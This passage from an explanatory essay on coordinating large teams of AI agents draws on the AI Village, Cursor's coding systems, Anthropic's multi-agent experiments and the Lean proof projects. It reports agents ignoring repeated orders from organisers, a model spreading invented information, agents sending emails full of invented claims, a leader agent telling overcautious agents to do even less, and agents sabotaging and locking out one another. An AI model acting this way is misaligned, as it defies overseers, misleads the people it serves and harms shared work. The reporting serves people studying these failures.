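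In the September debates, the agents ignored repeated orders to resume debating. Corrections seem to work better when they give agents something they can use immediately, such as a working link to the Mosaic's form or the news that a project's creator can switch on GitHub Pages. These are all anecdotes, and the agents' situations differed in many other ways.

The organisers can also remove an agent. They retired Grok 4 because it couldn't use the Village's tools, and o3 after it had spread invented information for months. Removal stops an agent from introducing new errors, but the other agents keep any false claims they have already saved. The group can also lose a capable member, as it did with o3, which had won the debate competition.

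It is hard to tell how much o3's removal helped. Claude Opus 4.5 joined the Village within days of it, and GPT-5.2 about two weeks later, so the group would probably have improved anyway.

### Who owns the work

Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes Cursor's first large groups, in which agents of equal status claimed tasks in a shared file. A lock prevented two agents from editing the file at once, but agents held it too long or failed to release it. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three because they spent most of their time waiting.

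Replacing the locks removed the queue, but agents made small, safe changes and left the difficult tasks to others. Cursor then divided the roles. Planners created tasks, workers completed them, and a judge decided after each cycle whether to continue. Lin reports that this solved most of the coordination problems, but the comparison is informal, with no count of failures before and after.

Appointing a leader may achieve little on its own. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes groups of up to 80 agents that had 12 hours to build a fantasy game. Some groups were told only to form teams, some received a list of roles, and some had one agent as chief executive. The prompts made little difference, and all the games were bad. They ran too fast for humans, and their interfaces were incomprehensible.

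In the experiment by Srinivasan and colleagues, unlike this one, naming a leader clearly helped. That leader was a safety lead with one specific duty, while a chief executive of a game has to know what makes a game good. Anthropic concludes that the models have poor taste in this area, which putting one of them in charge can't fix.

A leader can also spread its own mistakes. In Minecraft, Ada became leader mainly because she was first in the directory. The other agents had already become too cautious, and she ordered them to do even less.

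Who should resolve conflicts also depends on the system. Cursor initially removed an agent that integrated everyone's changes, because it caused delays and the workers could handle conflicts themselves. In the later, much faster system, workers tended to overwrite another worker's change or abandon their own, so Cursor added a neutral agent to merge conflicting changes.

### Records that agents have to use

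The Village's agents write handover notes and guides for newcomers, but Kozobarich found that they rarely reread them. They don't tell new agents that the guides exist, and they relearn the same lessons. The search tool hasn't solved this.

Cursor tried putting the record directly in the prompt. Agents maintain a shared Field Guide, and the software shows its index to every agent at the start. A line limit forces them to decide what matters. Lin calls the results promising but gives no figures.

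Cursor also has agents write down design decisions and link the code to them. A broken link stops the program from compiling, so agents can't ignore it. This was one of many changes between the older and newer software. Across four combinations of models, groups scored between 11 and 77 percent on the SQLite tests with the old software, excluding the run that Lin had paused, and between 73 and 85 percent with the new. The models and the four-hour limit stayed the same, so the software must account for much of the gain, but the comparison can't show which change mattered most.

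### Deciding in advance when to stop

A stopping rule works best when written before the work begins, because nobody has a finished product to defend yet. Factory, a company that makes coding agents, had one agent role write an executable standard for completion before other agents began recreating existing programs. The standard specified what the new program had to do and what evidence would prove that it did.

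The full system reproduced 40.3 percent of the behaviour of the video program ffmpeg, compared with 10.7 percent for the best single agent. This is the company's own comparison, and the full system had other advantages besides the standard. The result also shows that agents can fail to reach a clearly defined goal.

A rule can also limit how long agents work before they take a fresh look at the task. Cursor's judge ended each cycle, and the next one started fresh. Lin says these restarts were still needed to combat drift, and that agents sometimes ran far too long even with the judge.

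### How far better models help

By the end of 2025, the Village's agents stayed on task longer and coped better with setbacks than they had early in the year. The fairest comparison is between agents doing the same job at the same time. In a chess tournament, Claude Opus 4.5 played 15 matches and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet played 8. When the agents built a museum, Opus 4.5 made 18 exhibits and 3.7 Sonnet made 8.

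These figures measure pace, not quality. In the chess tournament, the only checkmates came from agents that used the program Stockfish to choose their moves. The Claude agents also caused a new problem in late 2025 when they tried to send about 300 promotional emails, most of which contained invented claims.

The results for 2026 vary by goal and by model. The second charity campaign was more elaborate than the first but raised less money. GPT-5.2 avoided o3's habits, while the older Gemini 2.5 Pro kept misclicking.

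Anthropic's experiments compare model generations more directly. In one, four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but individual agents also had private facts that favoured the right one. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85 percent of 400 attempts, while groups of the other models chose correctly 17 to 36 percent of the time. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right, so the failure came from how the groups shared and weighed information.

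In another experiment, three agents each had to translate the same program into a different language, and none knew about the others. Agents running on every model tested began to sabotage each other. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98 percent of 120 runs, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement. Some Mythos agents locked out the others before making peace, so greater ability also made them quicker to use force.

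In the game-building groups, a high share of merged changes did not always mean that agents were cooperating. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, but few were merged. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes merged, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked on the same files and still got most of their changes merged.

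Using newer models also doesn't stop copies of the same model from making the same choices. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name. In another test, agents sharing a system that could handle only a limited number of jobs flooded it with automatic requests. One run had 2.4 million requests and 117 accepted jobs.

Newer models aren't always more stable. Cursor wanted to use GPT-5.6 Sol for the SQLite test, but the model fell into runaway spirals that Lin hadn't seen in the other models, so Lin used the older GPT-5.5 instead. Lin suspects that GPT-5.6 Sol took the prompts too literally.

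### Large teams that finished the job

Several large teams completed long, difficult jobs in 2026. Two proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company did the same for the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. A fourth team looked for security flaws in software.

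| Job | Agents | Length | Structure | Human direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat, September | Dozens | 11 days | Shared graph of statements to prove | Occasional instructions |
| Fermat, November | 1,000 | 28.7 hours | One lead, 999 helpers and a shared database | None during the run |
| Finite simple groups, October | Dozens | 24 days | Blueprint with milestones | Staff directed the agents |
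| Security flaws, August | 45 | 27 million tokens | Shared forum, peer review and a separate arbiter | A prompt and 15 projects to search |

Anthropic reports that in early attempts at the first Fermat project, the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University's DAPLab (2026). The platform links each statement to the smaller statements its proof depends on, so an agent can ask which pieces are ready to work on. Agents had to use this record to find their next task, which was not true of the Village's handover notes. A researcher also set priorities from time to time, for example by asking for one theorem "to be done soon".

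The November team had neither Prove2Me nor a researcher to steer it. It used about a third as many output tokens and wrote a proof a seventh as long. But people had done much of the directing in advance by giving the agents 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence outline of the approach, the necessary definitions and 47 smaller results from the September proof. The agents also used a newer model, so the comparison doesn't show that Prove2Me was unnecessary.

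Martin reports that when about 100 agents shared a machine, more than half the runs had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. Giving every agent its own virtual machine solved this. The failure could easily have looked like a stall in the agents' logs, although it had nothing to do with their reasoning.

Human involvement was greatest in the Axiom project. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues name 31 human contributors and show the blueprint the agents started from. The agents wrote 43.1 million lines of Lean. The project had to resolve 34 significant problems in the published mathematics, so a blueprint that only followed the books would not have been enough.

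The security test is the only one of the four with a direct comparison to agents working separately. Using Mythos Preview, the 45 agents found 266 flaws, or about 10 per million tokens. Independent agents found 21, or about 3 per million. But the independent agents had to search specified parts of the code, and about half of the flaws the group found were elsewhere. In the specified parts, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable. Much of the group's advantage may therefore have come from its freedom to choose where to look. Only 12 flaws were found by both methods, which is a good reason to use both.

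Teams of agents can also manage with much less structure when their product is easy to test. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes having 16 agents write a 100,000-line compiler, a program that turns source code into a form a computer can run. The agents had no active human help, and their compiler could build the core of the Linux operating system.

### Checkable goals and open worlds

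The proof teams had protection against several failures that occurred in the Village. If an agent falsely claims to have proved a statement, Lean rejects the proof, even if other agents believe it. The job is finished once all 60 statements pass, and extra work such as building a dashboard can't improve the result.

Progress is also easy to see. The September team proved about 30,300 theorems in 11 days, or roughly 115 an hour, and Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* plots the running total day by day. If the theorems had come at random moments, even two minutes without one would have been unusual. They probably came in bursts, but a stall detector could have flagged any gap of about an hour. About 97 percent of the theorems went into the final proof, so the count mostly measured useful work.

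Few open-ended goals have anything like this. A charity campaign can reliably measure the money it raises, but the total changes rarely and depends on people the agents can't control. When it stays flat, the agents don't know whether their appeal is bad or nobody has seen it. A detector would flag the stall but couldn't show them what to do next.

Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) gives a reason to expect more of these successes. It predicts that developers will train models to coordinate, so designers will no longer have to assign every role by hand. The largest gains should come on jobs that can be split into parts with little shared context, which Epoch AI believes includes most economically important work. The November Fermat team, which organised itself with general tools, fits the prediction well.

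But agents can divide a job into parts and still have no way to check the whole. The fantasy game could be divided among programmers, artists and testers, but the agents still built something people couldn't play. Different agents could have worked separately on the Global Data Mosaic's eight parts, but even a thousand agents could have finished them all without finding out whether anyone wanted to participate.
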